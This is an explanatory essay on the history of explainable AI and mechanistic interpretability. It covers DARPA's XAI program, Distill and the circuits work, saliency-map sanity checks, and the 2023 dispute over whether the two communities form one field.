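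The press nevertheless treated the name as DARPA's. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016) introduced "Explainable AI" and "XAI" as terms the agency used. Gunning's 2017 update includes a slide of 14 headlines from April to November of that year, five of which mention DARPA. Another headline, from early May, reported that the software company Oracle was researching "Explainable AI". Because Gunning chose the headlines, they can't show how common the term had become, but they show that it was circulating outside the program within a year of the call.

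The methods were not new either. Gunning cited published work as a promising start for each of the three strategies. For deep explanation, he cited a 2016 paper on generating explanations of image classifications; for interpretable models, the rule lists that Letham, Rudin and colleagues had used to predict strokes; and for model induction, LIME. He also cited a 2015 study that had done, on a small scale, what DARPA was about to ask for. It had developed principles for explaining a simple text classifier, built an interface based on them and tested it with users.

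Comparing the call's references with the list of teams in Gunning's 2017 update shows how much DARPA relied on people who were already active. At least four of the eleven development teams included authors of work that the call had cited:

| Team | Researchers | Earlier work cited in the call |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Trevor Darrell, Zeynep Akata | Generating explanations of image classifications |
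| Oregon State | Margaret Burnett, Weng-Keen Wong | Explaining a text classifier to its users |
| UCLA | Song-Chun Zhu, Sinisa Todorovic | Learning models with a readable structure |
| Charles River Analytics | David Jensen | Learning models of cause and effect |

A fifth team, Raytheon BBN's, included Antonio Torralba of MIT, who had published work in 2015 on matching neurons to objects. DARPA's choice of researchers who already had relevant experience weakens the claim that it created a research community. But some of these researchers had not described their work as explainable AI, so the program may deserve credit for bringing them together under that name.

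Gunning and Aha had good reason to emphasize DARPA's role, but they did not claim to have started the field. They wrote that research on explainability had grown as the use of opaque models increased, and pointed to the many workshops on the subject at conferences on machine learning, AI and human-computer interaction. Their account is close to the one academics gave.

### If there had been no program

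Most of the technical work would probably have happened without DARPA, since LIME and the first ICML workshop both came before its call for proposals. Some of the teams might have worked more slowly or on other problems, but the members who had already published on the subject could have applied for funding elsewhere.

Without DARPA's program, the field might well have had a different name, since there is no obvious reason why a phrase from 2004 would have replaced the workshop organizers' term, "interpretability". A name determines what people search for and which papers they group together. But a popular label can make a field look newer and more unified than it is.

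Without DARPA's program, the largest difference would probably have been fewer experiments with people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that researchers test very few explainable AI systems on humans, which makes DARPA's 12,700 participants unusual. The teams might have run some of the online studies anyway, because those are fairly cheap. Supervised sessions with 1,900 people, a separate evaluator and a psychology team are much harder to fund from an ordinary research budget. They also produced the program's least favorable findings, including that an explanation can make a person's work worse, which researchers would have had little chance of discovering if they had judged explanations only by how convincing they looked.

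## The case that mechanistic interpretability was a new start

DARPA's teams tested whether explanations helped the people who received them. Chris Olah, a researcher at Google Brain and later at OpenAI, wanted to find the algorithms that neural networks had learned, whether or not this helped users. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Olah asked whether researchers could reverse engineer a neural network, and said that interpretability research generally didn't try to.

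If that is right, mechanistic interpretability began with a question of its own. Its supporters say it also had new methods and attracted different people. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the area, which distinguished the field by its "culture" and "research taste". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, credits Olah as one of the first to attempt a systematic program for understanding how neural networks work internally. Olah went on to work at Anthropic, and Amodei acknowledges that his account is influenced by what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

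### *Distill*

Olah and Shan Carter, also of Google Brain, launched the online journal *Distill* on March 20, 2017. In their launch announcement, Carter and Olah (2017) complained that traditional journals could not publish interactive diagrams, so people who made them got little academic credit. In a *Distill* article, readers could change a model in their browser and watch what happened. In another launch-day post, Nielsen (2017) listed early articles on attention in neural networks, a way of visualizing complicated data, and a network that generates handwriting. To edit the journal, Olah gave up writing about deep learning on his blog, where readers had opened the articles more than two million times (colah's blog, 2017).

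OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research supported the launch, and Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI joined the steering committee. Olah, Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean, DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, endowed a separate prize for clear explanations with $125,000. Open Philanthropy gave $25,000 of this, hoping to encourage a culture of deeply understanding how machine-learning systems work. The $125,000 was about 1% of what DARPA spent on its XAI program in fiscal 2017.

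*Distill* covered machine learning in general, but it mattered to interpretability mostly because of its articles on feature visualization. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) traces feature visualization to Google's experiments of 2015, which produced psychedelic pictures and a small art movement called DeepDream. To visualize a neuron, researchers repeatedly make small changes to an image, each calculated to make the neuron more active. The resulting picture exaggerates whatever the neuron responds to. This is evidence of cause and effect, because the procedure adds only what increases the neuron's activity. But the neuron may also respond to things the picture doesn't show, so researchers compare the picture with the real photographs that activate the neuron most.

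The journal stayed small and close to Google. In June 2018, The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher?* counted ten articles, only one of them from that year. Google employees accounted for 21 of the 26 authors, and the journal's editors for 12. Two months later, the editors' own assessment, *Distill Update 2018*, reported that the journal had reached more than a million readers and that its 12 papers averaged 23 citations each. The editors were volunteers who could spend 20 to 80 hours improving a single article before deciding whether to accept it. They had received 59 entries for the prize and had not yet awarded it.

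On July 2, 2021, the editors suspended *Distill* for a year. In *Distill Hiatus* (2021), they wrote that several volunteers had burned out and that they no longer believed in the journal's original purpose. They had expected a journal to win academic credit for unusual work, but came to think that open-minded institutions valued good articles wherever they appeared and that conservative ones still did not credit such work when a journal published it. The main obstacle for authors was the amount of work and the rare combination of scientific and design skills it required. The editors recommended that most authors self-publish. The hiatus has since become indefinite, and *Distill*'s website gives the journal's dates as 2016 to 2021. DARPA's program also ended in 2021.

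### Doubts about saliency maps

Olah wanted a new name partly because the old one had a bad reputation. In computer vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, and many of Olah's colleagues at Google Brain deeply distrusted them. In a 2024 post that Saphra and Wiegreffe reproduce, Olah recalled a senior colleague saying that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah hoped that a different term would persuade such skeptics to reconsider the research.

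The skeptics had good evidence. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map that explains what a model has learned should change when the model loses that learning, and they tested this in two ways.

First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back toward the input. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large image classifier. At each step, they compared the new saliency map with the original.

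Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The network memorized the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. If a network trained on medical scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same saliency maps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps could not be explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

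The methods differed sharply when the weights became random:

| Method | What it shows | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How strongly the score responds to each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Which regions support the answer, judged from a late layer | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, calculated with negative values removed at each step | Almost no change |
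| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Almost no change |
| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel values | Outline remains, but positive and negative values are scrambled |

The last method is an example of how a map can look right for the wrong reason. Its formula is

*E*(*x*) = *x* ⊙ ∂*S*/∂*x*

where *x* is the image, *S* is the model's score for a class and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the map is zero there too, whatever the model has learned. The digit's outline survives even if the gradient is random.

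Adebayo and colleagues also found that some saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. A person who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may conclude that the classifier recognized the bird by its shape, when the map would have shown that outline whether or not the classifier relied on it.

Two of the methods passed, so these results don't condemn all saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues described their work as a stepping stone rather than a verdict. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the failures could be due to the test images. If a digit is the only object in a picture, a random network and a trained one may both highlight it, and both maps would be reasonable. Yona and Greenfeld made images that each contained two objects, such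 as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. On such tasks it did as well as the plain gradient.

Been Kim, who helped found the ICML workshops and co-wrote the 2018 paper, also criticized saliency. So researchers in explainable AI were already finding faults in their own field when Olah began to look for an alternative.

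### How a network detects a curve

The alternative appeared in *Distill* as the Circuits thread, a series of articles published between March 2020 and April 2021. Its opening essay, *Zoom In*, claimed that networks are made of understandable features, that the weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. It acknowledged that other researchers had already suggested the first and third claims, so the case for a new start depends mostly on the second.

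Its best-studied example is a group of neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Like the network's other neurons, each one multiplies the activity of neurons in the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, and gives an output of zero if the total is negative:

*y* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)

A reader can't interpret the weights without knowing what each *x* represents, so the researchers started with the earlier neurons. They found that some were simpler curve detectors, each of which responded to curves at a certain angle.

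They then looked at the weights connecting one of these simpler detectors to a more sophisticated one at the same angle. The weights form a 5-by-5 grid, with one for each nearby position in the image. The large positive weights follow a curved path, and the weights around them are small and negative or close to zero, so the later neuron becomes active when the simpler detector finds a piece of curve at each point along that path. Simpler detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so a curve that bends the wrong way makes the later neuron less active.

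The explanation can be tested. When the researchers rotated an image that activated one curve detector, that neuron gradually stopped responding and the next one in the group took over. They also wrote a small program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers by hand, using only their account of the algorithm (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, *Curve Circuits*, 2021). The artificial detectors behaved much like the real ones. This is much stronger evidence than a convincing picture, because a mistaken account would probably have produced detectors that didn't work.

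*Zoom In* presented this as a different standard of proof. Some researchers wanted to judge interpretability with benchmarks, and others with user studies, as DARPA's teams had done. The paper proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making a specific claim about a circuit, predicting what would happen if someone edited its weights, and testing the prediction. In one such experiment, described in Olah's talk, removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right.

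Because the work is this precise, each finding covers very little. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and said that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network. *Zoom In* described the evidence that the same features appear in different networks as anecdotal.

Some neurons were also hard to interpret because they had several unrelated meanings. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Another neuron detected cars by responding to windows above wheels, but the next layer spread this information over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. The researchers called this superposition. It may save space, since a network can reuse a neuron for cars and dogs if the two rarely appear together. But if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 possible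 relationships. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to separate such meanings.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and Saphra and Wiegreffe date its first public use to the Circuits thread. In *Zoom In*, the word "mechanistic" appears in a closing note on author contributions, which says that Olah began trying to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons" in 2018.

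Some of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, where they began a new series of online reports, the Transformer Circuits thread, in December 2021. The subject changed from image classifiers to language models, and the team changed considerably. One of the thread's 2022 reports had 27 authors, of whom only Olah had also written *Zoom In*.

The first report in the new series explicitly defined the term. As Saphra and Wiegreffe quote it, mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse engineer the computations of Transformers, much as a programmer might turn "complicated binaries into human-readable source code". A binary is the version of a program that a computer runs, made up of instructions and numbers without the names and comments that helped the original programmer. In this analogy, a network's weights are the binary, and its features are the variables that a reader has to identify and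 name.

The analogy is imperfect because a binary usually comes from readable source code that somebody wrote, while training produces a network's weights directly. There is no guarantee that a readable version of the network is possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks do contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract.

The best-known result of the new thread, from March 2022, concerns induction heads. An attention head is a part of a Transformer that lets it use information from earlier in the text. Suppose a model has read the sequence "ABABA" and has to predict what comes next. A person would see the pattern and answer "B". The model can do this with two kinds of head:

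1. In an earlier layer, one head records at each position which letter came just before it. Each "B" now carries the information that it followed an "A".
2. At the final "A", an induction head searches for positions that followed an earlier "A". It finds a "B" and makes the model more likely to predict "B" again.

The same mechanism works on ordinary text. If a report has mentioned "Inception v3" and "Inception" appears again, the heads can help the model predict "v3", even if the name was not in its training data.

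Earlier studies of language models had described individual attention heads with predictable behavior. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the advance was to explain how pairs of heads work together. This explanation is still partial. Some researchers want mechanistic interpretability to account for the whole path from input to output, which would also require them to show how the model recognizes "ABABA" as a repeating pattern and how it turns the heads' information into a prediction.

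### How much survived the move to language models

In computer vision, circuits were a real departure from saliency maps. A saliency map that passes the randomization test shows which pixels mattered, but not what the network did with them. The curve circuit shows the calculation itself, and it comes directly from the weights, so randomizing them would destroy it. Many people in machine learning also followed vision research. At ICML in 2020, over three times as many papers referred to CVPR as to any ACL conference. Researchers who knew interpretability mainly as saliency maps on images could reasonably see circuits as a new field.

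Language researchers, by contrast, had only occasionally borrowed saliency methods, and most of their work already examined the inside of the model. The term "mechanistic interpretability", which Olah had chosen to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, therefore marked a much smaller difference in language research. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the new approach was crucial and novel in vision, but that in language its goals and methods continued an existing field.

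By 2023, even the use of gradients no longer separated mechanistic interpretability from saliency research. Researchers who called their work mechanistic were using gradients again, to estimate quickly which internal components affect an output. They could check these estimates by changing the components, so this was not simply a return to saliency maps.

The problem that Adebayo and colleagues had exposed also reappeared with sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check, training autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict which words would activate the feature. A high score on these predictions was supposed to mean that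 the feature was interpretable.

In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions got similar scores. The difference was clearer in the smaller models, and an earlier study of a single-layer Transformer had also distinguished the two. Even when the scores were close, Heap and colleagues found an important difference. Features from random models tended to respond to one or a few specific words, while those from trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers. The autoencoders had found something real in the trained models, but the standard score could not show it. As with saliency maps, an explanation could look good even if the model had learned nothing. In 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* again examined whether the method beats random baselines.

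The definition also became looser. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that many recent papers use "mechanistic" for any study of a model's internals, whether or not it establishes cause and effect. Nanda's guide classified one technique as mechanistic but not the paper it credited with that technique. In 2024 Olah described the term as an umbrella for a variety of things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have tried to narrow the definition again by requiring, among other things, that explanations be causal and falsifiable. Their definition would fit the curve circuit well but would exclude some research now called mechanistic.

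The claim that mechanistic interpretability formed a separate community is better supported. Evan Hubinger's post on *Zoom In* recommended the essay to readers interested in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Many newcomers joined because they feared advanced AI could threaten human survival and hoped that understanding models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their work on blogs, online forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing it in case it sped up the development of dangerous AI. Many researchers at the established natural language processing conferences didn't know this community was growing, and several who read its papers complained that the work repeated their own.

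## The case that there is only one field

The language researchers who complained that mechanistic interpretability repeated their work were also disputing that it was a new field. If the newcomers used methods that already existed, they joined a field instead of founding one. Saphra and Wiegreffe make this argument at length, but only for research on language models. Both are close to the language researchers' side of the dispute. BlackboxNLP's *Proceedings of the Sixth Workshop* (2023) list them on the program committee, and they published their paper at the next year's workshop. They also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular.

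### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers use the word in four ways, two technical and two cultural:

- *Narrow technical*: research that identifies causes inside a network. The explanation of induction heads qualifies because it specifies which heads lead to the prediction and how. A test that only compares inputs with outputs does not.
- *Broad technical*: any research that describes a model's internals. An example is training a classifier to read a word's part of speech from a layer's activity, without changing that activity to see what happens.
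- *Narrow cultural*: research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community. In 2022, Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* counted a technique called activation patching as mechanistic, but not that year's paper on editing facts in language models, which it credited with the technique.
- *Broad cultural*: any interpretability research, especially on language models. A survey first posted in 2024 had "causal interpretability" in its title. When a leading NLP journal published it as *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), the title said "mechanistic interpretability for NLP" instead.

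The cultural meanings depend on who the authors are. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or through AI alignment, and to NLP interpretability if its lead authors have close ties to the ACL community. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, wrote in 2024 that the distinction seemed to be mainly about "the authors' social network".

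A change of label is weak evidence that the two communities have merged. The survey by Mueller and colleagues is about causes, so it would also fit the narrow technical meaning of the term. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that researchers have practical reasons to adopt the popular term, such as attracting students and grants.

### What language researchers already had

Methods provide stronger evidence of continuity. This table pairs language research from 2016 to 2020 with later work that Saphra and Wiegreffe associate with the mechanistic community.

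| Method | Earlier language research | Later mechanistic work |
|---|---|---|
| Probing: training a classifier on a model's activity | Reading grammatical information, from 2016 | Reading whether a statement is true, 2023–2024 |
| Neuron analysis | Neurons linked to sentiment, syntax or bias, 2017–2020 | Sparse autoencoders that separate a neuron's several meanings, from 2023 |
| Attention analysis | Attention heads that follow sentence structure, 2019 | Pairs of heads that continue a repeated sequence, 2022 |
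| Causal intervention | Correcting activity to improve grammar, 2018; activation patching, 2020 | Patching to locate facts and circuits, 2022–2023 |

Activation patching shows how close the connection can be. Suppose a researcher wants to know which part of a language model supplies the location of a landmark:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save the activity of each component. The model predicts "Paris".
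2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of". It predicts "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one component's activity with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt.

If the model now predicts "Paris", that component carries information that affects the answer. The size of the effect is

effect = *P*(Paris | *x*, *h* ← *h*(*x*′)) − *P*(Paris | *x*)

where *x* is the Colosseum prompt, *x*′ is the Eiffel Tower prompt and *h* is the component's activity. If patching raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.60, the effect is 0.58. Researchers can repeat this for every component and see where the large effects are. A large effect does not reveal how the component works, or whether others do the same job. Barez and colleagues stress that changing a behavior is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it.

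Nanda's guide credited the technique to the 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two 2020 papers, one by Vig and colleagues and one by Geiger and colleagues. The Geiger paper, presented at BlackboxNLP, studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. It tested whether they had partly learned the logic of negation and of relations between words, such as that every dog is an animal.

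Geiger and others later developed the theory of causal abstraction. A researcher writes a simple algorithm that might describe the network, then checks whether changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. In 2022, AI safety researchers introduced causal scrubbing, which also tests a hypothesis about a network's internals. A reader of an online post on the subject thought the two methods were closely related and suspected that the safety researchers had not engaged deeply with the earlier work.

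Mechanistic interpretability researchers also repeated debates that language researchers had already had about whether correlations were enough, and whether a probe finds information in the model or learns it on its own. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that sparse autoencoders face similar objections.

Similar methods do not prove that one group learned from the other, since people working on the same problem may invent the same tool independently. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often started their reading lists on language models with work from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could miss the earlier research. Some later work, such as that on induction heads, went further than its precedents. Mechanistic studies of attention also confirmed their findings by intervention more often than earlier studies had.

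### The dispute of 2023

One of the most detailed complaints came from inside AI safety. In early 2023, Casper's *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* argued that the safety field's interpretability community was insular and had renamed existing ideas. Casper had often heard its members advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. A broader survey that Casper co-wrote in 2022 had 21 subsections. Only one was on circuits, and only four relied heavily on work from the safety community.

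Casper's main example was the neuron with several unrelated meanings. Machine-learning researchers had studied this as "entanglement" since 2012, and a 2016 paper on word meanings had used the terms "polysemous" and "superposition". *Zoom In* used "polysemantic" and "superposition" in 2020 and mentioned the entanglement literature only briefly, without a citation. Casper acknowledged that a later paper from the same group discussed that literature much more thoroughly.

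Replies to the post were mixed. Some readers welcomed the criticism and gave further examples. One reader thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word for some of Casper's cases, and another argued that reinventing and reframing ideas can be valuable.

Saphra and Wiegreffe collected similar complaints that language researchers made on social media that year. Yonatan Belinkov, an organizer of BlackboxNLP, called a new paper on controlling language models important but wrote that it failed to engage with about five years of relevant work. Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Michael Saxon complained that some people who studied language models did not meaningfully engage with the ACL literature.

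The newcomers defended their work by saying it had different aims and standards. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reports their argument that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into models. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) described the aim as recovering the algorithms a model has learned, with enough rigor that researchers don't fool themselves. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) contrasts probing studies, which start with a concept such as honesty and look for it in the model, with mechanistic research, which starts with the model's components and builds up.

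This defense is partly right, because two people can use the same tool to answer different questions. But different aims don't make a method new or excuse failing to cite its earlier uses. The standards were also uneven. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some popular mechanistic tools, including sparse autoencoders, needed separate experiments to show cause and effect.

BlackboxNLP's organizers tried to bring the groups together at their workshop in Singapore on December 7, 2023. They listed mechanistic interpretability among the topics, and the program included a paper by Nanda and two colleagues. The day ended with an hour-long panel on mechanistic interpretability, to which the organizers had invited researchers from that community. Nanda conceded there that mechanistic researchers had started submitting to general machine-learning conferences but not to the specialized language venues. One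 deterrent had been ACL's restrictions on posting papers before review, which ACL had dropped by 2024.

### How to tell one field from two

If there is only one field, its members should cite each other, write papers together, attend the same conferences and use the same methods. The available measurements of these are patchy.

Nobody appears to have published a count of citations between the two language-model communities. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) found that from 2015 to 2024, researchers in NLP, machine learning and computer vision each cited their own area 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would have if they had chosen papers evenly. NLP and vision were the most isolated from each other. That separation may help explain why people who had started with circuits in image classifiers overlooked work on language, but the study compared whole disciplines, not groups within them.

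In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues built a citation graph of 185,384 papers around two major NLP conferences. They found that most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other subjects, so frequent citation alone does not make two groups a single field. The graph did not separate mechanistic papers from other interpretability research.

Different vocabularies make such studies harder. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI research system with a database of about 13,000 studies related to mechanistic interpretability, warns that closely related mechanisms often have different names. A keyword search can therefore miss relevant work and make the communities look further apart than they are.

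Some researchers now work in both explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability. Mor Geva co-wrote the study of NLP citations and helped organize ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* in 2024. Geva and Saphra contributed to the survey by Barez and colleagues. These examples show that the groups overlap, but not by how much. Measuring the overlap would require a way to classify authors that does not already assume there are two communities.

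In a November 2024 talk based on their paper, Saphra and Wiegreffe reported that members of the mechanistic community rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite outreach. Mechanistic research still appeared at ACL. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) used a language model to classify papers from two 2025 conferences, and identified 108 of 1,978 papers at ACL and 79 of 2,871 at the vision conference CVPR as related to interpretability or explainability. A larger share of the ACL group than of the CVPR group was mechanistic, even though the approach had begun in vision. This may be partly because established language researchers had adopted the label.

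The overlap is clearest in methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) examined ten mechanistic interpretability papers. Two were about probing and two about causal abstraction, both methods that language researchers had helped develop. Ten papers are too few to show how common each method is, but they show that both now count as mechanistic. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Nanda described himself as "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective.

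For language models, then, the evidence supports one body of methods used by two communities that were still partly separate in late 2024.

### Where surveys draw the boundary

Recent surveys disagree about whether to define mechanistic interpretability by its history, its methods or the kind of explanation it offers.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. They think the clash between the two communities led to a productive dialogue, which is more hopeful than what Saphra and Wiegreffe report about attendance. They also say both communities share the goal of AI safety, but this is too simple, because Saphra and Wiegreffe describe fear of catastrophic AI as mainly the newcomers' reason for joining.

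*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field by its explanations rather than by community membership. These explanations must be causal and falsifiable, be about the model itself, and refer to things that really exist inside it. This separates mechanistic work from concept-based interpretability, which looks for human concepts in a model. The definition could include a language researcher's paper from 2019 and exclude a new one from a frontier lab.

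*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) covers work from 2018 onward, two years before the term was in public use. It excludes surface-level explanations and methods that only alter a model's inputs and observe its outputs.

Barez and colleagues come closest to the one-field view in their 2026 survey. They describe scattered communities as having "increasingly converged" under the term, and argue that much earlier research, including Hinton's and Elman's, can be considered part of the field's history. Saphra is a co-author, so the survey is not fully independent support for her earlier argument.

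Barez and colleagues also go beyond their survey's definition by covering ordinary probing in depth, even though it lacks the interventions that the definition requires. They mostly leave out causal abstraction, which they call "arguably mechanistic", because it needs a different theoretical framework. Yet that line of research produced one of the first patching papers.

### The weaker link to explainable AI

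None of this shows that mechanistic interpretability and explainable AI are the same field. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic interpretability as part of explainable AI, but this follows almost automatically from their definition of explainable AI as every effort to uncover how AI systems reason and behave. By contrast, *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, a funding proposal, promised analyses that go beyond "traditional XAI methods".

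*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares methods that attribute a model's output to parts of the input, to training examples and to internal components, and argues that they share core techniques. For the refused loan, researchers could remove the income figure from the application, remove similar applicants from the training data, or switch off a group of neurons, and check each time whether the decision changed.

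DARPA's program also asked whether an explanation helped its user, and the connection is much weaker here. Barez and colleagues call mechanistic methods largely human-centric, but they mean that people should be able to understand the results. Those people are usually researchers, so a circuit diagram can meet the standard even if a loan officer could not use it.

Language researchers had neglected users too. Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people in NLP, and 66% said explainability for users was one reason interpretability mattered. But respondents also said the research lacked human-centered work. The 2026 analysis found that relatively few conference papers evaluated their methods with people, and this was true of general machine-learning conferences, CVPR and ACL.

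## Did explainable AI outlast DARPA's funding?

Explainable AI kept growing after DARPA's XAI program ended in 2021, which suggests that the field did not depend on the program. The number of papers published each year continued to rise, researchers from the program found other funders, and the field got its own annual conference in 2023. DARPA itself turned to related problems in which explanation was at most one part.

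### What happened to the toolkit

*DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, an online post about the 2016 call, quotes the agency's plan to end the program with a library of software that others could refine for defense or commercial use. That library became XAITK. Kitware, a software company in New York State, wrote in *Understanding AI with Saliency Maps* (2022) that it led XAITK's creation.

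The Defense Department has continued to pay for work on explainable AI. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to continue work on XAITK and a second toolkit for AI robustness. Kitware said an earlier $1.7 million contract had covered open-source testing tools. The newer contract is worth about an eighth of what DARPA spent on its XAI program in fiscal 2018, and only part of it is for explanation.

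The toolkit also became narrower. DARPA's teams had worked on video, text, simulated drones and the psychology of explanation, but Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes XAITK as a platform for visual saliency algorithms. These algorithms produce the kind of map that many of Olah's colleagues at Google Brain distrusted. The Pentagon wants such tools to test AI systems before using them, so the intended user is now more a tester than an intelligence analyst or a drone operator.

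The toolkit's main package, xaitk-saliency, is still maintained. Its *Release Notes* list 18 releases, from version 0.2.0 to 0.12.0, and the *xaitk-saliency* page on DepScope, a website that rates software packages, shows a later one, 0.14.2. DepScope gives the package 20 out of 25 for maintenance but 0 out of 20 for popularity, and counts one maintainer. These scores are crude, but they suggest that the package survives because a few people are paid to maintain it.

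### DARPA's later programs

Several DARPA programs took up parts of the same aims. None of them was a second XAI program.

| Program | Date | Aim | Role of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | Announced August 2017 | Safety guarantees for autonomous systems that learn | Little or none |
| Adversarial AI for RF | Planned to start in fiscal 2019 | Protecting AI in radio and electronic warfare from deception | Required as far as possible |
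| In the Moment | Announced March 2022 | Algorithms that decide as trusted experts would | One way to earn trust |
| ANSR | Call for proposals in 2022 | Combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning | Possible side benefit |

DARPA's budget documents describe Assured Autonomy as an outgrowth of the XAI program, but this is hard to take literally because DARPA (2017) announced it on August 16, 2017, three months after the XAI teams' kickoff meeting. The announcement credited advances in autonomous cyber systems and in formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system will stay within certain limits. Researchers on the program built a learning system for avoiding other aircraft and tested it in a real plane. A proof that the plane will keep its distance can justify trusting it without explaining why it makes a particular turn.

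The radio program was more closely connected to explainable AI. In its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), DARPA requested $9 million for the program's first year. Although the program focused on radio, one of its requirements was that the resulting devices explain the actions they suggested in terms people could understand.

In the Moment has the strongest personnel link to XAI, because its first manager, Turek, ran the XAI program in its last years. He set out to find how to judge an algorithm when experts disagree about the right answer, as two experienced medics might about which casualty to treat first. The idea came from medical imaging, where radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places. If an algorithm's line falls within the range of the experts' lines, researchers call the algorithm comparable to a human.

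DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes a plan to measure the attributes that guide trusted medics' decisions in triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency, and build an algorithm to match those attributes. Triage professionals would then see decisions from a human, the matched algorithm and an ordinary algorithm, without knowing which was which, and choose which decision-maker they would delegate to.

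Kitware, which had an $11.5 million contract on the program, built one of these algorithms. A language model rates how strongly each option reflects the relevant attributes, and a simple calculation picks the option closest to the target. If a medic's preference for treating the most severe injuries is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, an option rated 0.7 beats one rated 0.3. The language model also writes a statement of its reasoning, which Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* presents as a source of transparency. The final choice is easy to check against the ratings, but nobody fully understands the model that produces them.

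In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), a conversation with Turek at the Washington research institute, interviewer Gregory Allen observed that a language model's explanation often bears no resemblance to what caused its answer. Turek agreed that transparency and explanations for users are separate capabilities.

In the Moment also measures trust differently from the XAI program, for which appropriate trust included knowing when not to rely on a system. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek kept the phrase "appropriate trust" but focused on people's willingness to delegate. In the second phase, which began in April 2025, the goal is for people to prefer the matched algorithm to the ordinary one 85% of the time, up from 60%. That phase was supposed to cover mass-casualty events, but Kitware describes its subject as cybersecurity.

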